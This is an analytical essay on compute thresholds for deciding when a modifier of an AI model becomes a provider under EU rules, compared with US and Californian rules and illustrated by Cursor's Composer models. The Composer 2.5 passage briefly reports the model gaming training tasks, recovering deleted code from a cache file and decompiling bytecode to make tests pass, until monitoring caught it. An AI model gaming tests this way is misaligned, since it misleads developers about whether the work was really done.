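For a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the April draft set the threshold at 0.3% of that compute and the July text set it at 33%, about a hundred times higher. They can't both mark the point where significant change begins. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify under either version, although reaching the April threshold would have cost only about $2,300 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

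Heim and Koessler's figures for fine-tuning give some support to a threshold of one third. Their largest ordinary case used 14% of the base model's compute. A 33% threshold is well above that, so it separates customisation from something closer to building a model. The figures are a reason to set the threshold above 14%, but not to choose a third over a fifth or over the quarter that California briefly adopted.

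### What the consultation could and could not settle

The Commission's public consultation, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, asked whether compute was the best available measure of how much someone had modified a model. FIZ Karlsruhe said no and compared the approach unfavourably with product safety law, which considers whether a plastic part has a sharp edge, not how long the manufacturer kept the plastic warm. It preferred to consider risks in use, or scores on the benchmarks that developers already publish to advertise their models. But when the Commission asked for examples of modifications that exceeded the proposed cutoff but shouldn't make the modifier a provider, the institute knew of none.

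AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from an association of banks and other financial firms, answered yes to the same question but said a modifier should become a provider only if the change also significantly expands the range of tasks the model can do or the kinds of input it can handle. AFME's members fine-tune general models for narrow jobs such as credit assessment, and they regard this as ordinary use.

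AFME's condition would reduce the burden on firms that specialise a model, and specialisation often makes a model less general. But the condition does not account for a model becoming far better at one dangerous task without gaining new ones. The Commission's standard covers changes in capabilities and systemic risk as well as generality.

Both responses addressed the fixed cutoffs in the April draft, so neither assesses the relative threshold, which the Commission introduced afterwards. The Commission says it considered the consultation, advice from experts convened by its Joint Research Centre, and a discussion with member states on 30 June, but it doesn't say which of these led it to adopt the relative threshold.

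### What a modifier above the line has to do

Crossing the threshold has modest consequences for most modifiers, because their duties cover only the modification. They must document what they changed, and their copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data they added. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission presents both the limited duties and a threshold high enough to exclude most fine-tuning as support for innovation.

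If the base is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. In its April draft, the Commission specified that the modifier would have to assess the modified model anew, using whatever information was available about the original.

This division makes sense. The modifier's training data adds to the original developer's, so the two companies can each document their own data and together describe all of it. Risk assessment can't be split this way, because a modifier can't test only the part of a model's behaviour that it changed. Somebody has to test the whole model, and the modifier is the one who has it.

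The same fraction triggers both sets of duties, though, for no obvious reason. A one-page description of new training data costs little, so a low threshold would do little harm. The expense of a full risk assessment favors a high threshold, but the greater danger from an untested systemic-risk model favors a low one. The April draft at least had separate numbers for the two cases. It also had a test that added the base model's compute to the modifier's, but the Commission dropped that test from the final text.

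### Cursor's Composer models

In July 2025 the European Commission accepted that few modifications might meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". It expected more modifiers to meet it as they used more compute. Within a year, at least one company reported compute far above the threshold.

When a modifier's training compute (M) equals a third of the base model's (B), it makes up a quarter of the total, so a modifier exceeds the threshold when its own training accounts for more than 25% of total compute. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also gives Lee Robinson's figure for Composer 2 as a share of total compute. By that figure, M is about three times B, or nine times the threshold.

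The successor went further. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and on its product page Cursor puts the share of compute that went into additional training and reinforcement learning at 85%. That gives

M / B = 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7

which is seventeen times the threshold. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a secondhand account, describes a company chart that divides the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2.5 and an earlier model, Kimi K2. If only the K2.5 half counted as the base, the ratio would be about 11.

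These figures come from Cursor, which has a commercial interest in presenting Composer as mostly its own work, particularly after it was criticized for not mentioning Kimi. Cursor may also have counted compute that the Commission would leave out, such as failed experiments. But the models would fall below the threshold only if Cursor had overstated its own compute ninefold for Composer 2 or seventeenfold for Composer 2.5.

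Composer 2.5 also illustrates the Commission's reasons. It was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it so that the codebase's tests pass. As the model improved, it began to find workarounds. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor noticed these workarounds with monitoring tools. Moonshot could hardly have tested for them, because they appeared during training that Moonshot didn't do.

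The documentation duty would be useful here too, because a provider would have to publish a summary of its additional pretraining and fine-tuning data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary of Composer 2.5, lists this data as undisclosed.

Whether Cursor is a provider under the AI Act depends on the ratio and also on whether the modified model is still a general-purpose model. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialising entirely in coding. The European Commission had given a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the definition, because it could competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines don't include that example, and a footnote says that "text" includes code. Composer 2 also began as a general model, and Cursor reports that people use it to answer questions and write plans as well as to edit files. The argument that Composer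 2 is too narrow has some basis, but it looks difficult to win.

AFME's proposal would treat Cursor much more leniently, because Cursor made a general model better at one kind of work that the model could already do. The one-third criterion gives the more sensible result here, since Cursor did most of the training, knows what data and rewards it used, and has the staff to document them.

If Kimi K2.5 is a systemic-risk model, Cursor would have the full set of duties. Otherwise, it would only need to document its changes, have a copyright policy and provide a data summary.

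The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and may amend or withdraw them. On 25 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to impose fines, the Commission still had the July 2025 text on its website. Its general guidance, including *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, repeats that only significant modifications make the modifier a provider, and names no company that has become one this way.

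A modification rule may not be needed for Cursor's next model. Cursor says it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. A company that trains a model from scratch is already its provider.

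## The case for combining compute with another test

A rule-maker might combine a fixed compute threshold with a relative one, because the two fail in different cases, or combine either with a test unrelated to compute. The rule's effect depends heavily on whether a modifier has to meet both tests or only one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) combined a fixed number of FLOP with a percentage in its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025. The rule was an export control and imposed no general duty to test models. It required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of certain models abroad. Recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners were largely exempt, and for everyone else BIS would refuse a licence by default.

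The control covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS left open-weight models out, because it knew of none above 10^26 and judged that for now the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also wanted people to be able to fine-tune an open model without needing a licence for the result. A closed model derived from an open one therefore stayed outside the control unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2, whichever is higher". (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has 2.5.)

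The regulation has two notes numbered 2. One is a technical note, which defines "operations" to include pretraining and all later training. The other concerns the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a range of widely used benchmarks. As a result, law firms read the clause differently. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* bases the 25% on the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) bases it on "the total training operations". The firms agree that the higher of the two numbers applies.

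ArentFox Schiff's reading is probably right. In its introduction, BIS uses "Note 2" for the note about the best published model, right after describing the 25% test. BIS also named the base model explicitly when it meant that model, as in its guidelines for approved data centres abroad, which allowed fine-tuning of a controlled model up to 25% of the training operations "of the original AI model" (BIS, 2025). The clause on derived models contains no such phrase.

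On this reading the percentage has nothing to do with the modifier's own base model. If R is the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, the test is

M > max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × R)

R is the same for every modifier, so this is a fixed cutoff that rises when somebody publishes a stronger open model. BIS specified that R should not fall as training methods improve, so the cutoff could not fall either. Tying the cutoff to the best open model suits an export control. BIS argued that nobody has a reason to steal a closed model weaker than one anyone can download, so how far a modifier has gone beyond the best public model matters more than how far it has gone beyond its own starting point.

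If "total" in Perkins Coie's wording includes the modifier's own training, the percentage test is M > 0.25 × (B + M), where M is the modifier's training compute and B is the original model's. This simplifies to M > B/3, which is the European Commission's criterion.

Neither version of the percentage would have mattered much at first. No known open-weight model was above 10^26, so a quarter of R was below 2.5 × 10^25, and the fixed threshold applied in every case. Perkins Coie put the most advanced models of any kind at about half of 10^26.

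A derived model also had to reach 10^26 FLOP in total before the control applied. Suppose a company starts from an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^25. The addition is above the fixed number and the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so exporting the weights requires a licence. If the base model took 5 × 10^25, the same addition brings the total to only 8 × 10^25 and no licence is needed. Composer 2's modification took about three times the compute of its base model, Kimi K2.5, so the total would have reached 10^26 only if Kimi K2.5 had taken at least 2.5 × 10^25. By the 6ND formula, that is about 130 trillion training tokens, ten times the leaked figure for GPT-4. Composer 2 would therefore almost certainly have been outside the American control, even though its modification was nine times the European threshold.

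The drawback of tying the cutoff to the best open model is that somebody has to work out R. BIS let companies classify their own models, using its guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify them. ArentFox Schiff expected self-classification to be troublesome for its clients.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the BIS rule as defunct, and the rule's Federal Register entry links to an item on the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Companies had been due to start complying with the licence requirements on 15 May 2025.

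### Higher-of and lower-of rules

The rule's numbers are still useful for showing how a higher-of rule works when the percentage does apply to the base model. That is the form M > max(T, rB). The two tests give the same threshold when T equals r × B, which happens at

B = T / r = (2.5 × 10^25) / 0.25 = 10^26 FLOP

Under a higher-of rule, the fixed number applies to smaller base models, where it is higher than the fraction, and the fraction applies to larger ones. A lower-of rule, M > min(T, rB), applies the fraction to smaller base models and the fixed number to larger ones.

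| Base model's compute (B) | A quarter of B | Threshold under the higher-of rule | Threshold under the lower-of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

With the same T and r, a lower-of rule covers every modification that a higher-of rule covers and many more, because a modification has to exceed only one of the two thresholds instead of both.

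A higher-of rule covers only modifiers who exceed both the fixed and the relative threshold. The argument for it is that each threshold excludes cases the other would cover unreasonably. A quarter of the compute of a 10^24 FLOP model costs about $175,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which many startups could afford, so a relative threshold alone would cover them. A fixed threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would exclude them, but on its own it would make a modifier responsible for a 4 × 10^26 FLOP model after adding only about 6% of its compute, when other people had made almost all of it. Anyone who exceeds both thresholds has spent a lot of money and done a substantial share of the training, so the argument from ability to pay and Mowshowitz's argument from authorship both apply.

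Under the higher-of form, most modifiers also don't need to find out B. A company whose own compute is below T knows it has no duties, whatever model it started from, so only companies above T have to ask about the base model. Under a lower-of rule, the companies below T have to ask, and they are the least likely to have a compliance department or a contact at the original developer.

A higher-of rule solves only half of the problem of fixed numbers going out of date. If base models grow until T looks trivially small, the fraction sets the threshold instead. But if better training methods make a run below T dangerous, the rule doesn't cover it, because the modifier must still exceed T. A lower-of rule has the opposite weakness. The fraction can cover a run on a small base model after T has become too high, but if T has become too low, the rule still covers every run above it.

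A regulator would choose a lower-of rule if it thought that missing a dangerous model was much worse than burdening a harmless modifier. But the rule would also cover modifications of small models. For a base model trained with 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of that compute costs less than $2,000. Few people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have such small modifications in mind, so a workable rule would need a minimum size for the base model or the modification.

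The case for accepting either of two tests is stronger when they measure different things. The April 2025 draft of the European guidelines would have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if its own compute was large enough, or if its compute pushed the combined total, including the base model's, past 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg approve of the second test because it stops companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.1 × 10^24, bringing the total just above 10^25. The first company's model was below the threshold, and the second company used only 26% of the original compute, less than the third that the final guidelines require. Because the Commission dropped the test of combined compute, neither company is the provider of a systemic-risk model under the compute thresholds.

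### Compute and consequence scanning

All these combinations measure compute, so none of them would catch the hate-speech fine-tune that led Hacker and Holweg to conclude that some modifiers must become providers. Hacker and Holweg propose a test that would. They call it compute and consequence scanning, and under it a modifier becomes a provider if either:

- the modification uses more than one third of the base model's compute, or
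- a structured scan of the likely consequences finds a major new risk.

(They attribute this threshold to the Commission's April draft, but it first appeared in the July guidelines.)

The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to find weak points in a product or process. They list the ways it could fail, then rank each failure by how severe, frequent and easy to detect it would be. The modifier would apply the same approach to the changed model before releasing it, to check whether the change creates a serious risk or makes an existing one substantially worse.

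Hacker and Holweg propose a combined test after rejecting two simpler options. The first treats every fine-tune as substantial until thorough testing shows that the model's risks have not materially changed. That follows the AI Act's logic, but many companies that fine-tune models lack the staff for such testing. The second relies on compute alone, which is clear and cheap but misses small changes with large effects. The combined test uses both a compute threshold and a scan, and each is meant to compensate for the other's weaknesses. Hacker and Holweg concede that a threshold of one third looks high and that very few modifications would exceed it, but they accept a high threshold as long as the scan always accompanies it.

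Pairs of similar modifications illustrate the scan. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a model on its own well-curated industrial data generally introduces no major risk and remains an ordinary user. A company that fine-tunes the same model with the same compute on hate speech, or on data from a source known to be heavily biased, becomes a provider. A compute threshold would treat both companies the same, because only their data differs.

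The second pair involves retrieval, where the model looks up documents while answering and its weights stay the same. Connecting a model to the files of an agency that oversees nuclear facilities probably raises significant new risk, while connecting it to an ordinary corporate archive does not. Neither uses any training compute, so any rule based on M treats them alike.

In a third example, a factory connects a model to outdated maintenance manuals, and a worker following the model's instructions is hurt. A scan might well predict this serious danger, but Hacker and Holweg still would not make the factory a provider, because the AI Act's tests for models compare the answers with the documents and would not reveal that the documents are wrong. They think negligence law gives the factory a better reason to keep its manuals current, and in retrieval cases they would reserve provider status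 for catastrophic consequences.

That is a sensible result, but it adds a step to the test. After finding a major risk, the modifier also has to consider whether a model provider's duties would help address it. Engineers can identify the risk, but assessing the duties requires a judgment about how product liability, negligence and the AI Act fit together, and most small companies would have to pay a lawyer for that.

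### The cost to small firms and the loss of certainty

Hacker and Holweg describe the scan as a moderate burden. It probably is for a single company, since someone who knows the data and the intended use could do a basic version in a day or two. But they write that scanning remains necessary in each case, even for a change of settings or an output filter. If a thousand companies adapt the same open model, all of them will have to do the scan, and most will find nothing.

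In the same article, Hacker and Holweg also argue that the law should put duties on the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. They use this to explain why the developer of a coding model should carry a provider's duties, so that one company acts instead of a thousand downstream. The same reasoning counts against scanning by every modifier. It doesn't defeat the proposal, because the original developer can't examine training data it has never seen, and the modifier can prevent harm from a hate-speech fine-tune at the lowest cost. But it suggests limiting the scan to changes where the modifier knows something the developer doesn't, which would exclude temperature adjustments.

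The scan also catches more ordinary projects than the hate-speech example suggests. Hacker and Holweg discuss a model that falsely accuses a real person of a crime after being fine-tuned on data that includes news reports. They conclude that scanning the data would have revealed a significant risk to that person's rights, so the company is a provider even if it used very little training compute. By that reasoning, a local newspaper that fine-tunes a model on its own archive to help reporters write headlines would also be a provider. It would have the basic documentation and copyright duties, and the heavier duties only if the change affected systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the newspaper would not be a provider.

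A company that disagrees with the result can produce extensive evidence that its modification is not substantial. In practice, this means testing the model before and after the change, and Hacker and Holweg rejected the first option because of that expense. Large companies could afford to contest a finding, but small ones would usually have to accept it. The article proposes simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms, which would lower the cost of being a provider, though they would remain liable for harm.

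The combined test also makes a company's duties less certain. A company below the Commission's one-third threshold can be fairly confident that it has no provider duties. Under the combined test, it wouldn't know whether it had those duties until it finished the scan, and two careful people can disagree about whether a risk is "major". The problem gets worse after an accident, when a regulator who knows what went wrong reviews a scan by somebody who didn't. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by listing the kinds of data and use that count as major risks, or by protecting any company that did an honest scan and kept a record of it. A list would lose some of scanning's flexibility, but a small firm could read it quickly.

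Scanning may also miss the changes that most worry its supporters. Hacker and Holweg reject a compute-only rule partly because a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in significant and unexpected ways. A scan relies on predicting a modification's consequences, so it will flag training on hate speech, whose effects are easy to predict. But if harmless-looking data changes a model's behaviour in a way that nobody foresaw, a desk-based scan will probably miss the change, and only tests on the finished model will find it. The combined test therefore works well only for modifications that are obviously dangerous.

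Under a compute threshold alone, a company that deliberately makes a model more dangerous with little training has no provider duties. To reach such a company, a regulator needs a second test. A short list of dangerous purposes and data sources, applied regardless of compute, would catch most of these companies at much lower cost than universal scanning.

### Deciding which training counts

A second test can also determine which compute counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute and use capability tests to assess later improvements. Pistillo and Villalobos would also count fine-tuning compute once the fine-tuning creates new general capabilities.

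Heim and Koessler's version is simpler, and it works well for a company that trains its own model. That company exceeds the threshold through pretraining, so it already has duties, and it can test each improved version as part of them. It works less well for a downstream modifier. If the modifier's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't count, the modifier never becomes responsible for the model and has no duty to run the capability tests that were supposed to cover those improvements. The original developer can't run them either if it doesn't have the modified weights.

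The boundary between compute that counts and compute that doesn't would also matter. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 and then used reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's approach would count the pretraining and ignore the reinforcement learning. Cursor's published compute share for Composer 2.5 covers both, so nobody outside the company could apply the rule to it. A modifier near the threshold could stay below it by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

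Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal handles this better because a large amount of post-training can count. But it looks circular. If fine-tuning counts only when it has created new general capabilities, someone has to measure those capabilities before adding up the compute. The regulator would then already have better evidence than compute and could use it directly.

Strictly speaking, the proposal is not circular, because a model can gain general capabilities and still fall below the compute threshold. The capability test determines whether fine-tuning has made the model more general, and so whether the fine-tuning compute counts toward the total. The total then determines whether the whole model is large enough to deserve attention. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. If the fine-tuning creates new general capabilities, the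 total is 1.1 × 10^26, above a threshold of 10^26 such as California's. If it doesn't, the total stays at 9 × 10^25.

A developer still can't know its total until it has finished training and tested the result, so it loses the advance notice that was one of the main reasons for using compute. It also has to decide what counts as a new capability. If a model solved 5% of a set of problems before fine-tuning and solves 40% afterwards, one developer could call that a new capability and another could call it an improvement to an old one. Calling it an improvement removes all of the fine-tuning compute from the total, so companies near the threshold have a strong incentive to do so.

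For example, if Composer 2's gains in coding are specialisation rather than a new general capability, none of Cursor's fine-tuning compute counts under the proposal. Like AFME's condition, the proposal would miss a model that became far better at one dangerous task.

Regulators could avoid most of these problems by sorting training by method. Compute used for continued pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning could count toward the threshold automatically, while brief instruction tuning could be exempt unless tests showed new general capabilities. Companies would then know before training starts whether most of their compute counts. But regulators would have to update the categories as methods change.

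BIS took a simpler approach in the Diffusion Rule and counted all training compute, including pretraining, fine-tuning and any later training. It also counted some compute that others had used. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the compute used to train it as well. A small model distilled from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore exceed 10^26 FLOP even if its own training used very little compute. BIS specified that no operation should count more than once, even if the same parent model contributed by two routes.

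If all compute counts toward the total, including fine-tuning, a capability condition is mostly unnecessary. A small fine-tune barely changes the total, so a developer gains little by proving that it created nothing new. The condition matters only when a developer uses a lot of compute on fine-tuning without making the model more general. That fine-tuning has usually made the model much better at something, and it makes sense to find out what that is.

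## How each rule treats large and small base models

Whether further training makes a company responsible for a model can depend more on the base model than on how much compute the company uses. The table below compares Europe's one-third criterion with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in California's vetoed SB 1047 for base models of five sizes.

The dollar figures assume that Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, rents for $2.74 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes this price from an index of transactions in mid-October. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At half that rate, it performs 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP costs about $15 million. This excludes the cost of staff, data and failed runs.

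| Base model's compute (B) | M that triggers the one-third rule | Rough cost of that M | 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | $51,000 | 300 times B |
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | $510,000 | 30 times B |
| 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.1 million | 3 times B |
| 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $51 million | 30% |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | $510 million | 3% |

Reaching the fixed threshold costs about $46 million in every row. The rental prices used here are about twice those that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. The median advertised rent was higher still, at $3.53 an hour, and using it would add almost 30% to every cost.

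Only the bottom row shows a case that SB 1047 would have covered. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied the 3 × 10^25 FLOP threshold only to base models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, so a model of exactly 10^26 FLOP would not have qualified. The other rows are hypothetical and show what the same threshold would do if a legislature applied it to every model.

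### The complaint that the fraction is lenient and harsh in the wrong places

A company that uses 10^26 FLOP, about $150 million of compute, to further train a 10^27 FLOP model has no provider duties under the one-third rule, because it has used a tenth of the original compute. A startup that uses a thousandth as much, about $150,000 of compute, on a 10^23 FLOP model becomes a provider, because it has used as much as the original developer. If the large company had instead used its 10^26 FLOP to train a new model, the European Commission would have presumed that the model posed systemic risk, because 10^26 FLOP is ten times the threshold for that presumption.

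The example is extreme, since few outsiders may ever get the weights of a 10^27 FLOP model. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP. The large company must also know B or be able to estimate it. If it can't, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk base model. The company's compute is far above that.

A fixed threshold applied to every model would be uneven in the opposite direction from a relative one, because it would be lenient on changes to small models and strict on changes to large ones. A company could use 200 times the original compute to modify a 10^23 FLOP model, leaving almost nothing of the original developer's work, and have no duties. Another company would become responsible for a 10^27 FLOP model after adding 3% to its original compute.

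Small models also take less compute to modify, as the European Commission says in reply to the complaint, but this explains only part of the difference.

Take two models with 10 billion and 1 trillion active parameters. Heim and Koessler describe developers increasing the parameters and the training data together, so suppose the larger model also learned from 100 times as many tokens, 170 trillion against 1.7 trillion. By the 6ND formula, the smaller model took about 10^23 FLOP and the larger one about 10^27. If a company now trains each of them on the same 2 trillion new tokens, the results are:

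- On the small model, the run uses 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and costs about $180,000. That is 120% of B, so the company becomes a provider.
- On the large model, the run uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and costs about $18 million. That is 1.2% of B, so the company doesn't.

Modifying the small model takes a hundred times less compute, but its relative threshold is ten thousand times lower. The compute savings would fully offset the lower threshold only if developers had enlarged their models without adding training data. They may do that more often if they run short of text, but so far they have increased both model size and data.

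The reply also leaves out the cost of complying. Writing documentation and a copyright policy costs roughly the same for any size of model. A hypothetical cost of $20,000 would add about 40% to a $51,000 training run and almost nothing to a $510 million one. A startup near the threshold would therefore have a reason to stop training early, and a large company would not.

Three features of the European rules limit the harm to small firms. Duties cover only the modification, so there is less to write. A modifier who releases the model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, doesn't have to write the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. (It still needs the copyright policy and the data summary, and a startup that sells access to its model doesn't qualify.)

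The rule also has a minimum model size, because modifiers can become providers only of general-purpose models. The European Commission generally takes these to be models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, so the top row of the table is close to the smallest model covered. The April 2025 draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. At the old threshold, a one-third rule would have covered modifications costing about $5,000.

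The complaint is partly right. If the rule is meant to put duties on companies that can afford them, a threshold set at a fraction of B does this badly. The better defence of the fraction is that it measures how much a modified model differs from its base model.

### The argument from equal doublings

Suppose that each doubling of training compute improves a model by about the same amount, so that capability grows with the logarithm of compute. A modification then brings a gain proportional to

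log2((B + M) / B) = log2(1 + M / B)

which is the number of doublings that the modification adds. At the one-third threshold this is log2(4/3), or about 0.42 doublings, for every base model. A fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP adds about 8 doublings to a 10^23 FLOP model, 5 to a 10^24 model, 2 to a 10^25 model, 0.38 to a 10^26 model and 0.04 to a 10^27 model.

Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute of large training runs was doubling about every six months, so the relative threshold of 0.42 doublings equals two and a half months of growth. The fixed threshold equals two and a half years of growth for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but about a week for one trained with 10^27 FLOP. If the law is meant to identify models that have changed a lot, it makes little sense for one threshold to represent such different amounts of growth.

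Scaling laws support the logarithm because, under them, each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the prediction error that more training can still remove. If, for illustration, a doubling removed 5%, then adding a third of B would remove 2.1% at every size. Adding the fixed amount of compute would remove 22% of the remaining error on a 10^24 model and 0.2% on a 10^27 model. The token-ratio calculation for the European criterion supports the same conclusion by counting data instead of compute.

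The link from error to capability is looser. The research site Our World in Data, drawing on figures from the research group Epoch AI, attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to more compute, larger datasets and bigger models. This supports the claim that capability rises with compute, but it doesn't show that the rise is logarithmic.

The argument can hold without the exact shape, though, as long as the gain depends only on the ratio M/B. Any rule that triggers at the same gain for every base model must then trigger at the same ratio, and that rule is M > rB.

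The assumption is reasonable for continued pretraining, because a company that trains a model on more text of the same kind is doing roughly what the original developer would have done by continuing the first run. But the gain may be smaller than 0.42 doublings suggests. A developer who plans a run with a third more compute can spend some of it on a larger model, while a modifier usually has to keep the model the same size and add only data. The one-third rule then applies after a smaller improvement, so it is somewhat stricter than it looks. How much stricter depends on whether the base model was already too small for the data it was trained on.

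The assumption may fail for post-training because the scaling laws don't cover it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which is 2.3 to 4.3 doublings. Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of pretraining compute, which by the formula should bring only 0.014 doublings.

The formula gives little information about a case like Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5. That training used about three times the original compute, bringing the total to about four times, which the formula counts as two doublings. But some of the added compute went into reinforcement learning and some into pretraining on mostly code. The resulting model may be far more than two doublings better at programming and no better, or even worse, at writing history essays. A single number for capability doesn't show this difference, whichever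 threshold the regulator uses.

If post-training gains depend mainly on the choice of tasks and data, a threshold set as a fraction of the base model's training compute may not treat all models equally. A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would not necessarily do better, because it would miss the same low-compute improvements, which are far below it too.

### The level a model reaches

Even if using one-third of B to modify a model always brought the same improvement, a regulator might have no reason to care about equal improvements, because danger may depend on what the finished model can do rather than how much it improved. A weak model could improve a lot and still be unable to help anyone attack a power grid, while a small improvement to one of the strongest models may be enough to make it able to help.

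Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP of ordinary pretraining. One company starts from a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 1.5 × 10^26, or 17%. The total is 1.05 × 10^27, so the modified model is dangerous. Another company starts from 10^24 and adds 2 × 10^24, or 200%, which leaves its model at less than 1/300 of the dangerous level. The one-third rule makes only the second company a provider.

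Heim and Koessler give another reason to worry about small steps at the frontier. More capable models attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so the same failure does more damage. An improvement that makes a model the best available could bring it millions of users, while a larger improvement to a weak model may bring it none.

This is a strong reply to the argument from doublings, but it doesn't support every fixed threshold. M > T counts only the modifier's own compute. If it applied to all models, a company that added 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a 10^24 FLOP model would have duties, with a total of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that added 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a 10^27 FLOP model would have none, although its model took over 30 times as much compute. B + M > T tests the level reached, because it includes the base model's compute.

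Frontier models also already have a responsible developer. If that developer has tested the model thoroughly and left a margin for changes others might make, a small later improvement is less worrying. In April 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, went further and assumed in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk.

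That assumption looks weaker now that a company has reported using several times its base model's compute. It is also hard to see how an original developer could leave the right margin. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique for predicting how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

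The argument from the level reached is most convincing when the base model is just below a threshold for safety duties, because nobody has had to assess it. The AI Office gave this reason for the combined-compute test in its draft, saying that if the original model didn't count as a systemic-risk model, its provider would never have looked for systemic risks, and a modifier could push the model over 10^25 FLOP without anyone having checked for them.

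### Matching the rule to the aim

A regulator may use a compute threshold to identify models that have changed, models that have reached a dangerous level, or companies with the money to do safety work. Much of the dispute about large and small base models arises because people judge a rule designed for one of these aims by how well it serves another.

The relative threshold M > rB is the best compute rule for identifying changed models, because a heavily modified small model is a different model and a lightly modified large one mostly isn't. The rule is lenient on large base models and harsh on small ones, but this matters little for this purpose because documentation goes out of date when a model changes, whether the change cost $50,000 or $50 million.

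Compute is an indirect measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two approaches a regulator could take. It could test the original and modified models and compare their capabilities or their answers to individual questions. Or it could use cheaper proxies, such as the amount of compute, the amount of data and the fine-tuning method, after experiments had shown how well these predict a change in behaviour. The one-third rule uses such a proxy, but its fraction was set without those experiments. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose no threshold for either approach because they regard that as a legal and policy choice. They also write that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so a regulator has to pick the fraction by deciding how much change makes new paperwork worthwhile.

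The study deliberately does not address which changes make a model riskier. Fine-tuning a model to forget what it knows about biological weapons, for example, would be a real change in its behaviour but would make it safer.

To find models at a dangerous level, a regulator needs a combined test, B + M > T, with some protection for people who barely change a large model. The April draft partly provided this protection by applying its combined test only when the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold. A student who fine-tuned a model already above 10^25 FLOP would not have become a provider through that test. But a company that added 10^23 FLOP to a model of 9.95 × 10^24, at a cost of about $150,000, would have had to assess the systemic risks of a model it had changed by 1%. A minimum for M would prevent this. So would requiring the original developer, which has more of the information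 needed for testing, to test any model that comes close to the threshold.

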